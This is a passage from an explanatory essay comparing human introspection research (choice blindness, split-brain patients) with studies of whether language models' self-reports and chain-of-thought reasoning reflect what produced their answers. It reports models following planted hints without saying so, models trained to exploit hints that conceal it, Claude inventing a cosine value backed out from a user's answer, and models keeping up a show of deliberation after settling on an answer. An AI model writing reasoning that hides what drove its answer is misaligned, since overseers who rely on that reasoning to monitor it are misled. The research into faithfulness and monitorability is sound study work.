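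However, it might have done so by becoming less confident. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that heavily penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose a model chooses the first of two options 70% of the time after reasoning. If its immediate answer gives that option a probability of 99%, the divergence is 0.78. An uninformative prediction of 50% for each option gives a divergence of only 0.08. An instruction that merely made the model less confident could therefore have brought its score much closer to the ideal of zero.

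Naphade and colleagues looked for an explanation inside another model, Qwen3-32B. When they asked it to predict its choice, one of its later layers drew on the text of the dilemma more evenly than when they asked it to answer immediately. Imposing this pattern when the model answered immediately accounted for about 24% of the difference between the two responses. They suggest the model was considering the dilemma more broadly. If so, it predicted its choice by thinking harder about it, much as people find out whether they believe it will rain by considering the weather.

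### Preferences that nobody could guess

A better way to prevent models from relying on general knowledge is to give them preferences that general knowledge would not suggest, as Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues did in 2025. For example, a model might choose washing machines for a character called Gregor Samsa. The researchers randomly choose how much Samsa cares about price, noise and three other attributes, and whether he prefers more or less of each. They train the model on choices that follow from these preferences but never state the preferences. Then, in a new conversation, they ask the model how heavily it weighted each attribute.

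The reports of two trained models correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for untrained models. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of accurate reports can't account for this difference, because a model couldn't have learned from a shared theory that Samsa likes noisy washing machines. Nor could the model have inferred the weights by rereading its choices, because it had made none in the new conversation.

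The untrained models are a weaker comparison than Morris and colleagues' observers, though. These models had general knowledge but had not seen the choices used in training. An observer who had seen those choices could have estimated Samsa's preferences, so what the trained models learned counts as privileged access only if we assume the observer does not see them.

Atkinson and colleagues used the same design to find out what differs inside a model when its reports are accurate. They trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on the preferences of 100 characters, leaving the original weights unchanged and training small sets of added weights, called adapters. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, began to describe the preferences it had learned. Two of the smaller models gave reports that tended to be the opposite of the truth, and the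 researchers can't explain why.

A model can act on a preference for some time without being able to report it accurately. Early in the largest model's training, its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to make reports.

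Atkinson and colleagues think the difference depends on where the preference is in the network. When they removed the adapters one layer after another, they found that the later version of the model depended on layers five or six places closer to the input. If a preference only takes effect near the end of the network, the model may have too few layers left to put it into words. To test this, they retrained a 40-layer model that could not report its preferences, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Its reports became much more accurate.

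They then made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the preferences of the same new character and chose well, but only one could report accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means unrelated ones. The average was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

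These estimates are indirect, so Atkinson and colleagues also switched off most of each adapter, keeping only the parts that mattered most for one task, and tested the model on the other task. In the accurate models, they recovered the same share of the adapter's effect with about a tenth as many parts. This is good evidence that accurate models use much of the same learned material for both tasks.

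The scores of the two groups overlap, so a particular model's score can't show whether it is trustworthy. Some accurate models had low scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but do not come from what guides its choices. An observer test alone would not identify such a model, because the test compares reports only by accuracy.

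### Accuracy without inspection

A report and a choice can have a common source without anyone having inspected it. The models trained on Samsa's preferences gave their reports in a conversation where they had made no decision, so they had none to observe. They are more like someone who says she likes Thai food than someone who knows why she picked the Thai restaurant tonight. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of a process as it happens.

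An experiment by Naphade and colleagues suggests that a model could easily acquire such knowledge. They trained a small model to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model also became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never been trained on. It had learned to associate each question with a word, and it could use this association to predict its first word as well as to produce it.

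The ways of passing an observer test therefore fail under different conditions.

| Source of the report | Example | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stored self-knowledge | "I always hate small homes" | Something unusual influences this particular choice |
| Self-simulation | Imagining the choice and seeing which home wins | The question is about how the choice came about |
| Inspection | Noticing during the choice that size is deciding it | The influence never becomes noticeable |

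Singh and colleagues argue that inspection requires a second-order representation, an internal state that represents another internal state. They point out that every answer a language model gives depends on its activations. A model that judges whether a film review is favourable uses its internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting. They compare inspection to what programmers call reflection. An ordinary program uses the values it holds in memory, while a reflective program can also get a description of those values and act on it.

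This standard is demanding, and Singh and colleagues recognise that other theories of introspection require less, including theories on which we learn about ourselves by inference or by thinking about the world. The people who chose homes have not met it either. Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is plausible, but their results would look the same if people had merely built up accurate beliefs about their own tastes. If those beliefs were accurate enough, the difference might not matter to someone who only wanted to recommend a home to them, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether they would notice when something else started to influence their choices.

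An experimenter could test this by changing how people choose without telling them and seeing whether their reports change too. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues, which other researchers have found can affect choices of this kind. People who relied on settled beliefs about themselves would keep reporting the old weights. Reports of the new weights would be hard to explain without introspection, unless observers who saw the same choices could do equally well.

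The shoppers who chose stockings failed a test somewhat like this one, but they made a single choice, and nobody had told them to watch how they made it. Morris and colleagues also propose guiding people to pay attention to the process while they are choosing. If this guidance made people's reports more accurate without giving them new evidence about their choices, the improvement would be unlikely to come from better theories about themselves.

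## Does giving reasons for a choice one never made show blindness to one's own mind?

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had at least chosen the stockings they praised. Two other kinds of experiment provide stronger evidence of confabulation, because people explain choices they can't have made for the reasons they give. In split-brain studies, the patients have had surgery that cut the main connection between the half of the brain that makes the choice and the half that speaks. In choice blindness studies, an experimenter secretly swaps the option people chose for the one they turned down.

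### The chicken and the shovel

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand and receives signals from the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people only the left one supports speech. If an experimenter flashes a picture to the left of where a patient is looking, the patient usually can't say what it was but can still pick out the object by touch with the left hand.

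The American neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga used this to separate a choice from its explanation. Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* describes how he showed each hemisphere a different picture and the patient pointed to a related card with each hand. Both hemispheres could see the cards.

| | Right hemisphere | Left hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shown | Snow scene | Chicken's foot |
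| Hand controlled | Left | Right |
| Card pointed to | Shovel | Chicken |
| Able to explain aloud | No | Yes |

Gazzaniga then asked the patient why his left hand was pointing to the shovel. The shovel went with the snow scene, which had not reached the hemisphere that controlled his speech. The patient answered immediately that the chicken claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

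Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that is always trying to explain what the person does. According to Discover's *The last of the split brain patients*, he also uses this idea to explain why the patients still tend to feel like one person. The biographical article *Michael Gazzaniga* recounts that he formed the theory while testing patients with his student Joseph LeDoux. One patient, known as P.S., could spell out answers using his right hemisphere, which could not produce speech. Such a patient could in principle give two explanations of the same choice, and the spoken one would come from the hemisphere with less information about the choice.

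It is less clear what this shows about people with intact brains. Carruthers cites such patients to support his view that we know our decisions by interpreting ourselves, but their surgery removed a source of information that other people may still have. If a driver's fuel gauge is disconnected and he estimates his fuel from the distance he has driven, we learn that he can estimate it, but not that he ignored the gauge when it worked. The patient's answer was also a sensible guess, since he could see the shovel and knew about the chicken's foot. An onlooker who knew only that much might have said the same.

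The patient didn't feel he was missing anything, and this does seem to carry over to people with intact brains. He could have said that he had no idea why his hand was pointing there, but he readily gave a reason. If a person with an intact brain also lacks information about what caused a choice, we should expect her to answer just as readily. Studies of about a dozen patients with a long history of epilepsy can't settle whether she does lack it.

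The separation between the hemispheres may not be complete either. Discover describes a patient who received the word "smile" in his right hemisphere and "face" in his left, and then drew a smiling face with his right hand. Some information about the smile must have reached that hand, even though the left hemisphere, which mainly controls it, had received only "face".

### Swapping the faces

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to give people with intact brains false information about their own choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant a photograph as the one chosen and asked for the reasons. Three of those six times, it was the photograph the participant had rejected.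 The experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each picture. When the participant pointed to one, he laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve.

Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly, and the researchers excluded them. The rest noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Counting everything they said or identified in interviews afterwards raises the figure to 26%. Participants noticed more switches when they could look for as long as they liked, but they did no better when the two women looked quite different.

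Participants also explained choices they hadn't made. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say that dark hair was the reason. That can't have been the reason, so we know that this person's explanation was wrong, whereas nobody could tell which of the people who said "Tide" were wrong.

Johansson and colleagues expected these explanations to sound different from genuine ones. They asked raters to compare explanations given after switches with those given after ordinary choices, without telling them which were which. The raters found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident the explanations were, in their length or tense, or in how often people laughed or had no reason to offer. People were more likely to question their own motives after a switch, but they did so in only 5% of those explanations.

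Confabulated reasons resemble truthful ones, so we can't recognise them by how they sound. The researchers mention a more radical interpretation, on which confabulation is normal and we need an argument for thinking that a report is truthful. The similarity doesn't establish this, just as a good forgery's resemblance to a real banknote is no evidence that real banknotes are forged.

People might also explain switched and unswitched choices in the same way, by looking at the photograph in their hand and saying what is attractive about it. If the photograph hasn't been switched, their answer will at least be true of the woman they chose, so no one will have cause to doubt that it was their reason. But this can't explain every answer, because some people gave reasons that fitted only the original photograph, such as praising a smile when the woman in front of them looked solemn. Those reasons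 must have come from the original choice.

People also miss switches in what they taste and smell. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, then to sample their choice again and explain it. The researchers had secretly switched the contents of the containers, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or a tea that smelled of mango and one that smelled of Pernod, they noticed no more than half.

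### Do people come to like what they were given?

If people sincerely believe they chose the other face, they might prefer it later. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) examined this possibility. Several studies have reported this change in preference, though not all findings agree.

Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, tested this on a computer with 80 people. The screen showed two faces for three seconds, then covered them with pictures of card backs. Participants moved the cursor to the face they preferred, saw it again, and picked the feature that had mattered most. They could instead press a button marked "I actually prefer the other face". On some trials the program switched the faces, and on others it forced the cursor towards the wrong face. Sometimes it did both, so the cursor went the wrong way but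 the participant still got the face she wanted.

| What the program did | Face shown as the choice | How often people rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The one they wanted | 1.6% |
| Switched the faces | The other one | 23% |
| Forced the cursor | The other one | 73% |
| Did both | The one they wanted | 59% |

Most surprisingly, people who got the face they had wanted usually rejected it if the cursor had gone the wrong way (last row). They seem to have relied more on where they had tried to move the cursor than on recognising the face.

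Participants later chose again between some of the same pairs. After they had wrongly rejected a face, the odds that they would choose it again were about 2.6 times lower. After a forced cursor, the odds that they would choose their original favourite were about 3.6 times lower. But Vogel and colleagues found no significant change when the program had only switched the faces, as in the card trick. This matters because they cite changes in preference as evidence that people take the switched choice for their own. However, they could easily have missed a small effect.

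### Noticing and saying nothing

Moore and Haggard, in a commentary on Johansson et al. (2006), *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, raised the possibility that people may see that something is wrong and keep quiet about it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. The researchers asked increasingly direct questions, then described an experiment in which someone switches the faces. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a switch. When the researchers told them what had happened, many were surprised and some did not believe it.

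Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested more directly whether people notice a switch without saying so. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which then showed them the photograph they had not chosen on eight of 30 trials. The researchers measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, as they looked at the photograph for five seconds before explaining their choice. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, then told them about the switches and had them pick out the switched pairs from a sheet.

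People reported 56% of the switches at the time but picked out 84% afterwards. They later identified 83% of the switches they had clearly not reported (115 of 138). Only 10 people mentioned the first switch when it happened, but 31 picked it out at the end. Ten people mentioned no switches at the time, yet later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight, and nine of them said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. One participant exclaimed that they hadn't chosen the picture, then gave reasons for choosing it.

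If someone picks out a switched pair afterwards, that doesn't prove they noticed the switch when it happened. A person who remembers explaining a picture of a lake may see it beside a mountain on the sheet, think "I would have chosen the mountain", and correctly conclude that the pictures were switched. The answers people gave before they heard about the switches are better evidence. Thirty of the 41 mentioned that the pictures had changed, including some who had said nothing about it during the task.

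The evidence is weaker for faces, which Grassi and colleagues used in a second experiment with 23 people. They reported 60% of the switches at the time but picked out only 43% afterwards. They later identified 20 of the 68 switches they had let pass, but they also wrongly picked about 9% of the pairs that nobody had switched, so guessing alone might account for about six of those 20. The researchers recorded answers from 20 people, 11 of whom mentioned the switches before being told about them. Once told, everyone who answered claimed to have noticed, but this means little because 84% of the people in Johansson and colleagues' interviews were confident they would notice the kind of switch they had just missed.

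Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of silent noticing "conclusive". That seems about right for the colour photographs, because people described the switches before anyone mentioned them. It doesn't show that most people in the original card trick noticed too, because they had three switches instead of eight, and the experimenter appeared to hand them the picture they had pointed to. The computer study also asked people to guess which photograph others had rated as more beautiful, which gave them less reason to insist on their own choice.

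The pupil measurements are only weak evidence that people noticed switches they didn't report. Pupils widened after switches whether or not people reported them at the time, but to treat a wide pupil as a sign of noticing, we need to know how pupils respond when people don't notice. In the first experiment, the best evidence on this comes from switches that people neither reported nor later identified, and the researchers had usable measurements for only 16 of these, from 11 people. The estimated widening was 0.25 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.65 for switches people reported at the time. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.25 estimate runs from −0.11 to 0.61, so pupils may not have widened at all, or may have widened nearly as much as for the reported switches. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons had little statistical power.

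In the second experiment, pupils did widen after switches that people neither reported nor identified. Perhaps people noticed the switches and then forgot them, which is easy to do with unfamiliar faces, or perhaps their brains responded to the mismatch without their becoming aware of it. Pärnamets and colleagues had earlier found wider pupils after unreported switches too, and suggested that people were making more mental effort without knowing about the switch. Pupil data alone cannot rule out either explanation.

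### Politeness, trust and being told to look

If people keep quiet out of politeness, they should speak up more when they have less reason to trust the experimenter. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that participants reported more switches when the experimenters seemed less reliable. But a clumsy experimenter may also affect what people believe. Someone handed an unexpected photograph has to decide whether she has misremembered or the experimenter has made a mistake, and she will more readily blame an experimenter who has already made mistakes. She may also watch him more carefully.

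Remington, White and colleagues (2024), in *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people*, reached a different conclusion. They reasoned that if politeness keeps people from reporting switches, autistic adults should report more of them, because they are less susceptible to social pressure. The 16 autistic and 21 non-autistic adults they tested showed choice blindness at equivalent rates. With groups this small, a moderate difference would be easy to miss. The autistic participants also made less consistent choices when they saw the same faces again. If their preferences were weaker, they may have noticed fewer switches, which could have offset a greater willingness to mention them.

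Vogel and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence against the politeness explanation. The same people who accepted 77% of the plain switches rejected 73% of the faces they got when the cursor went the wrong way, so they were evidently willing to press the button. A misbehaving cursor is an obvious fault that nobody needs to feel awkward about, but politeness can't explain why they rejected the face they had wanted.

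A simpler test is to tell people about the switches in advance and ask them to report any they see. Johansson and colleagues wrote in 2005 that most participants would have spotted the switches immediately if warned. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, found that people still missed some. Reluctance to speak is a poor explanation for these misses, because participants had been asked to report any switch they saw.

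Vogel also scanned people's brains as they explained choices they hadn't made. He found activity in regions that people use to understand others, and takes this as support for the view that we interpret ourselves the way we interpret others. But those regions may also be active in other tasks, and explaining why one woman's face is more attractive than another's involves thinking about people anyway.

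### Guiding people back to the choice

Even people who fail to notice a switch might be able to describe their choice accurately with help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 30 students, each of whom made 15 choices. After two of the three switches, the experimenter asked, as usual, why they had chosen that face. After the other switch, he left the photograph face down and interviewed them about the choice for 17 to 45 minutes.

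The interviewer invited people to return to the moment when they saw the two pictures, to hear his question again, and to say where they now saw the faces and how large they were. He then asked what they had looked at first, what happened next, and how they knew they had decided. He never asked "why". When they began to justify the choice or talk about their general tastes, he led them back to that moment. Some described going back and forth between noses and hairlines, as in a spot-the-difference puzzle. Others had imagined saying hello to each woman and noticed how they felt about it.

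The interview made a large difference to how many switches people detected.

| | With the interview | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed on turning over the photograph | 8 of 25 (32%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Identified only later | 12 of 25 (48%) | 11 of 48 (23%) |
| Never detected | 5 of 25 (20%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |

Most detections after an interview therefore came at the end of the experiment, when the researchers asked whether anything had seemed odd and, if necessary, explained the trick. The higher rate is still impressive, because the interviewed people had waited much longer to see the photograph again and should have forgotten more. Petitmengin and colleagues attribute it to repeated recall. They conclude that the descriptions rested on reliable memories of the choice, and therefore that people can gain access to how they decide.

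The first part of this is plausible, but it also suggests that the interview may only have strengthened a participant's memory of the face, without giving her any better access to how she chose it. An interviewer who repeatedly asks her to picture the face is helping her rehearse it. Researchers could check this by having another group spend the same time picturing the faces without discussing how they chose.

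The interviewer also knew which photographs were wrong, since he had switched them himself. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using a second person but decided not to, partly because this would have changed the original trick. They say the recordings show he never suggested anything about the faces. His manner might still have encouraged people when they turned over the card or answered the final questions, and a transcript wouldn't reveal that.

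Detecting the switch shows only that someone remembers which face she chose. In Miller's terms, she remembers the product but could still be quite wrong about the process. In Petitmengin and colleagues' analysis, nearly everyone who detected the switch after an interview had kept a mental image of one face while looking at the other. Those who missed it had gone by feeling, and most of them also gave detailed and consistent accounts of how they had chosen. If those accounts were accurate, as the researchers believe, detection is a poor test of whether people know how they decide.

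### Three readings of the silence

When someone accepts the wrong photograph and explains why she chose it, at least three things might be happening, and how far we can trust her reasons depends on which.

| Reading | What her reasons would be | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't notice | Sincere, but not the reasons for her choice | She misses switches even when researchers pay her for each one she catches |
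| She notices and says nothing | Something to say, for the sake of politeness or the task | She describes the switches when asked privately, before anyone reveals them |
| She had no firm preference | Perhaps true of what she likes now | She misses switches mainly in pairs where her choice varies from day to day |

Only the first reading is clearly confabulation. If she knows she chose the other woman, she isn't sincere when she explains why she chose this one. On the third reading, she may have chosen almost at random and then found she liked the woman in the photograph well enough. When she says "I like her eyes", she could be right about her present preference and wrong only in thinking that it explains her choice.

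Some evidence supports the third reading. Grassi and colleagues found that people reported more switches when they were confident in their choices, and fewer when the two faces had similar attractiveness ratings. They also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands noticed about 85% of switches, and others in which people more often noticed changes to answers they felt strongly about. Hall and colleagues' jam study is compatible with this reading, even though nobody could easily confuse grapefruit with cinnamon-apple, because two jams can taste very different and still be equally good. To test this reading, researchers would need to measure how strongly each person prefers one option, for example by asking her to choose between the same two jams on ten separate days before switching them.

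Different readings can also be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. Many of Grassi and colleagues' participants reported some switches but not others. Estimating how often each reading applies in a single experiment would therefore be more useful than looking for one explanation of every case.

None of these tests would show whether people know why they choose one face over another when nobody has switched the photographs. To find out, researchers could ask for reasons while the chosen photograph is still face down, as Petitmengin and colleagues did, so that people can't read their answers off the picture. They could then alter the feature a person names. If she says she chose a woman for her smile, they could edit the smiles out of a new set of photographs and see whether she chooses those women less often than when they are smiling.

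## Do the reasons a language model writes match what produced its answer?

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers can change the reasoning or the question and see whether the answer changes. They can delete a step, insert a mistake, or repeat the question without a hint that may have influenced the answer. This is close to removing one of a person's reasons to see whether she still makes the same choice, which nobody can do. These experiments help show whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the answer, or only plausible.

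### Reasoning that the model goes on to use

Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. It is a self-report because it consists of statements about how the model is reaching its answer, and the human self-report it most resembles is thinking aloud. But according to Fox and colleagues, thinking aloud hardly affects how well people perform, whereas models often do better when they write out their reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave an assistant model with 175 billion weights eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On algebra problems, it got 28% right when it answered immediately and 43% when it wrote out its reasoning first. It also improved on six of the other seven sets, but by less than five percentage points on each.

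Writing out intermediate steps can help a model reach an answer because it has only a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token. Once it has written down an intermediate result, it can use that result to compute the tokens that follow. The written reasoning can therefore be part of the process that produces the answer, whereas a shopper who explains her choice after making it gives her explanation too late to affect the choice.

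A model can also describe its reasoning correctly without introspecting. If a user asks how it got an answer, it can reread the steps it wrote, which the user could also do. Lindsey therefore doesn't count a report as introspective if the model could have inferred it from its earlier output.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers without writing out the steps. It uses two pathways at once, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that finds its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first gives a total near 92. The second gives a 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. The estimate can be fairly rough, since anything between 90 and 100 would lead to the same result.

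When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Part of this is close to the truth, since one pathway does combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no carrying, and the model's account leaves out the estimate. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding.

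A person might also recite the school method after doing something else. Suppose she works out 36 + 59 by adding 36 and 60 to get 96 and taking away 1, then says that she carried the one. She would be describing how the sum is supposed to be done, like the clinicians who reported the weights their profession had taught them. But she had to hold 96 in mind, so Ericsson and Simon would expect her to be able to report it if someone asked her straight away. It is less clear that the model could have reported its estimate. Its two pathways may be more like the process by which she recalls that 6 and 9 make 15, which she can't describe either.

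The researchers have good evidence for their account of the last-digit pathway. In one test, the model had to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to get the year right in a citation. When the researchers replaced the part that handles a 6 and a 9 with the part that handles two 9s, the year changed from 1995 to 1998. However, Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, so the model may have done some carrying that the method missed.

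If Claude had written "carry the 1" before it answered, it could have used those words to work out the tens digit. When Claude writes such an explanation after answering, it can be a mistaken account of how Claude reached the answer.

Writing the steps first doesn't guarantee that they are faithful, though. The researchers also asked Claude to find the cosine of a large number, which it can't calculate on its own, and multiply the result by 5. In the prompt, the user said they had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the researchers found that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When they changed the user's number, Claude's steps changed to reach the new one. When the problem needed only the square root of 0.64, Claude calculated it correctly whatever the user suggested.

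### Planting a cue

Anthropic's researchers need a few hours to trace what a model does with a prompt of a few dozen words. Most studies use a quicker test that doesn't require looking inside the model. Researchers add a cue to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

For example, researchers might pick one wrong option for each of 100 questions. Without a hint, the model chooses that option 10 times. With a hint pointing to it, the model chooses it 40 times and mentions the hint in 15 of those cases. The model might have given about 10 of the other 25 answers anyway, so it followed the hint without mentioning it on roughly 15 of the 100 questions.

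Nisbett and Wilson used much the same method with their word pairs, but it works better with models. People remember a question they have already answered, so researchers have to compare different groups. They can give a model the same question as many times as they like, with and without the cue, and measure how much the cue affects its answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test for written reasoning in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they biased models towards particular answers, for instance by attributing an answer to an expert or by arranging the answers to worked examples in a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers hadn't mentioned position.

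In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to models trained to reason at length before answering, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission. When the researchers rewarded models in training for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to, the models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

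A model can sometimes leave out a hint without being misleading. If a friend tells you the answer to a puzzle and you then see why it is right, you might reasonably explain it without mentioning your friend. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model had more reason to discuss a hint that didn't fit its working. But this excuse doesn't apply to the cases that worry people most, in which a model adopts a wrong answer and writes an argument for it.

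### What newer models mention

The rates vary widely among newer models. Young gave 498 exam questions with the same six kinds of hint to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that changed its answers, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

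Many models write their reasoning separately from a shorter answer for the user. A keyword search found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that models almost never acknowledge the hint only in the answer. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. They may instead leave it out because the answer is meant to be short, just as they leave out most of their reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the answer learns much less about what influenced it.

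In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models, including leading commercial ones. They used only questions that the model could usually answer correctly, and hinted at a wrong answer by placing it in a block of data accompanying each question. Every model followed the hint without mentioning it, and did so more often than chance would explain. Calculated as in the example above, the rate ranged from 3% of questions for two models with public weights to 38% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models that followed hints most often were not the most likely to leave them unmentioned. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, followed the most hints but left them unmentioned at only an average rate.

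A model can mention a cue without saying that it acted on it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. In one scenario, a user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also has information about the user's politics. That information is either a plain summary or raw material such as browsing history, and it comes either in the user's message or from a tool, such as a program that fetches the user's files.

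All 15 models stated the decision more often when the cue was a plain summary, and more often when it came from the user than from a tool. The gap between user and tool cues ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. But a model that seldom states such decisions may also seldom tailor its answers to the preference. Gema and colleagues therefore calculate the share of all answers that follow the preference without stating the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those don't state the decision, the share is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. This share was also higher for every model when the cue came from a tool.

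Some of these answers may have matched the preference by chance, since each scenario had only two opposing sides. The researchers reduced this problem by using only cases where the same model had taken no firm position without the cue.

Gema and colleagues also instructed models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and say how it had shaped the answer, much as one might warn people to watch their own thinking. The gap in disclosure between cues from tools and cues from users narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models disclosed cues from users less often, so the instruction hadn't made their reasoning more informative.

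The case for treating written reasoning as a plausible story is strongest when a model invents arguments for a conclusion it picked up elsewhere. Dhoot and colleagues saw this develop in OLMo-3, whose developers have published versions from successive stages of its training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model often wrote that its own calculation gave one option but that it would go with the suggested one. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed fewer of these hints, but when it did follow one, it tended to find a new way to derive the suggested answer and present this as its own insight. The share of followed hints it didn't acknowledge rose from 43% to 57%. This result comes from one family of models, so it doesn't show that such training generally has this effect.

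Sceptics can also point to an experiment called "Reasoning Theater", cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. Researchers used models' activations to show that some models had settled on an answer early and then kept writing as if they were still deciding.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

If the reasoning is only a story, changing it should make no difference to the answer. Lanham and colleagues changed it in four ways.

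| Change to the reasoning | If the model doesn't rely on what the text says | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short and ask for an answer | The answer stays the same | The answer often changes |
| Put a mistake in one step and let the model continue | The answer stays the same | The answer often changes |
| Replace it with rows of dots | Accuracy holds up, because the model only needed more time to compute | Accuracy falls |
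| Reword it | Accuracy falls, if the benefit came from the exact wording | Accuracy holds up |

The model did no better with rows of dots in place of written reasoning than when it answered immediately, and rewording the reasoning made little difference. So where writing out the reasoning helped, its content seems to have mattered.

The results of the other two tests varied widely with the type of question. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest set right without writing out any reasoning, so it rarely needed any.

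One of the algebra problems shows how closely the model could follow its own text. It had to find 24% of 30%, and correctly got 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it continued from there to 6%. This wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, even though the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%. The original question still gave the right figure, so the model evidently relied on the altered step.

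Later studies have found that models rely on their written reasoning to varying degrees. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) reports that two models that answer questions about sound changed their answers much more often when researchers cut, corrupted or replaced their reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that models often needed little of their reasoning to reach an answer, but relied on it more when they split a question into smaller ones and answered those first. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes identifying which steps matter most by corrupting steps at different positions and deleting everything after them.

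If a model gives the same answer after a step in its reasoning is corrupted, it may still have relied on the original step, because it may have detected the error and ignored it. Lanham and colleagues also point out that written reasoning could accurately describe how a model reached its answer even if the model wrote it afterwards.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the written reasoning is complete, either. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5. If researchers had changed 0.8 to 0.6, Claude might well have answered 3 instead of 4. The written figure would then have passed the test, even though Claude didn't mention that it came from the user's suggestion. Claude would be like Sylvia, who gave her real reason for choosing the stockings but didn't know where that reason had come from.

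Researchers could separate these cases by combining the two kinds of test. They could keep the reasoning a model wrote when given a hint, remove the hint from the question, and ask for the answer again. If the model still gave the suggested answer, the hint would have acted through the text, and editing the reasoning could correct the error. If the model went back to its original answer, the hint must have influenced it without going through the text, and editing the reasoning could not correct the error.

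### Problems a model cannot solve silently

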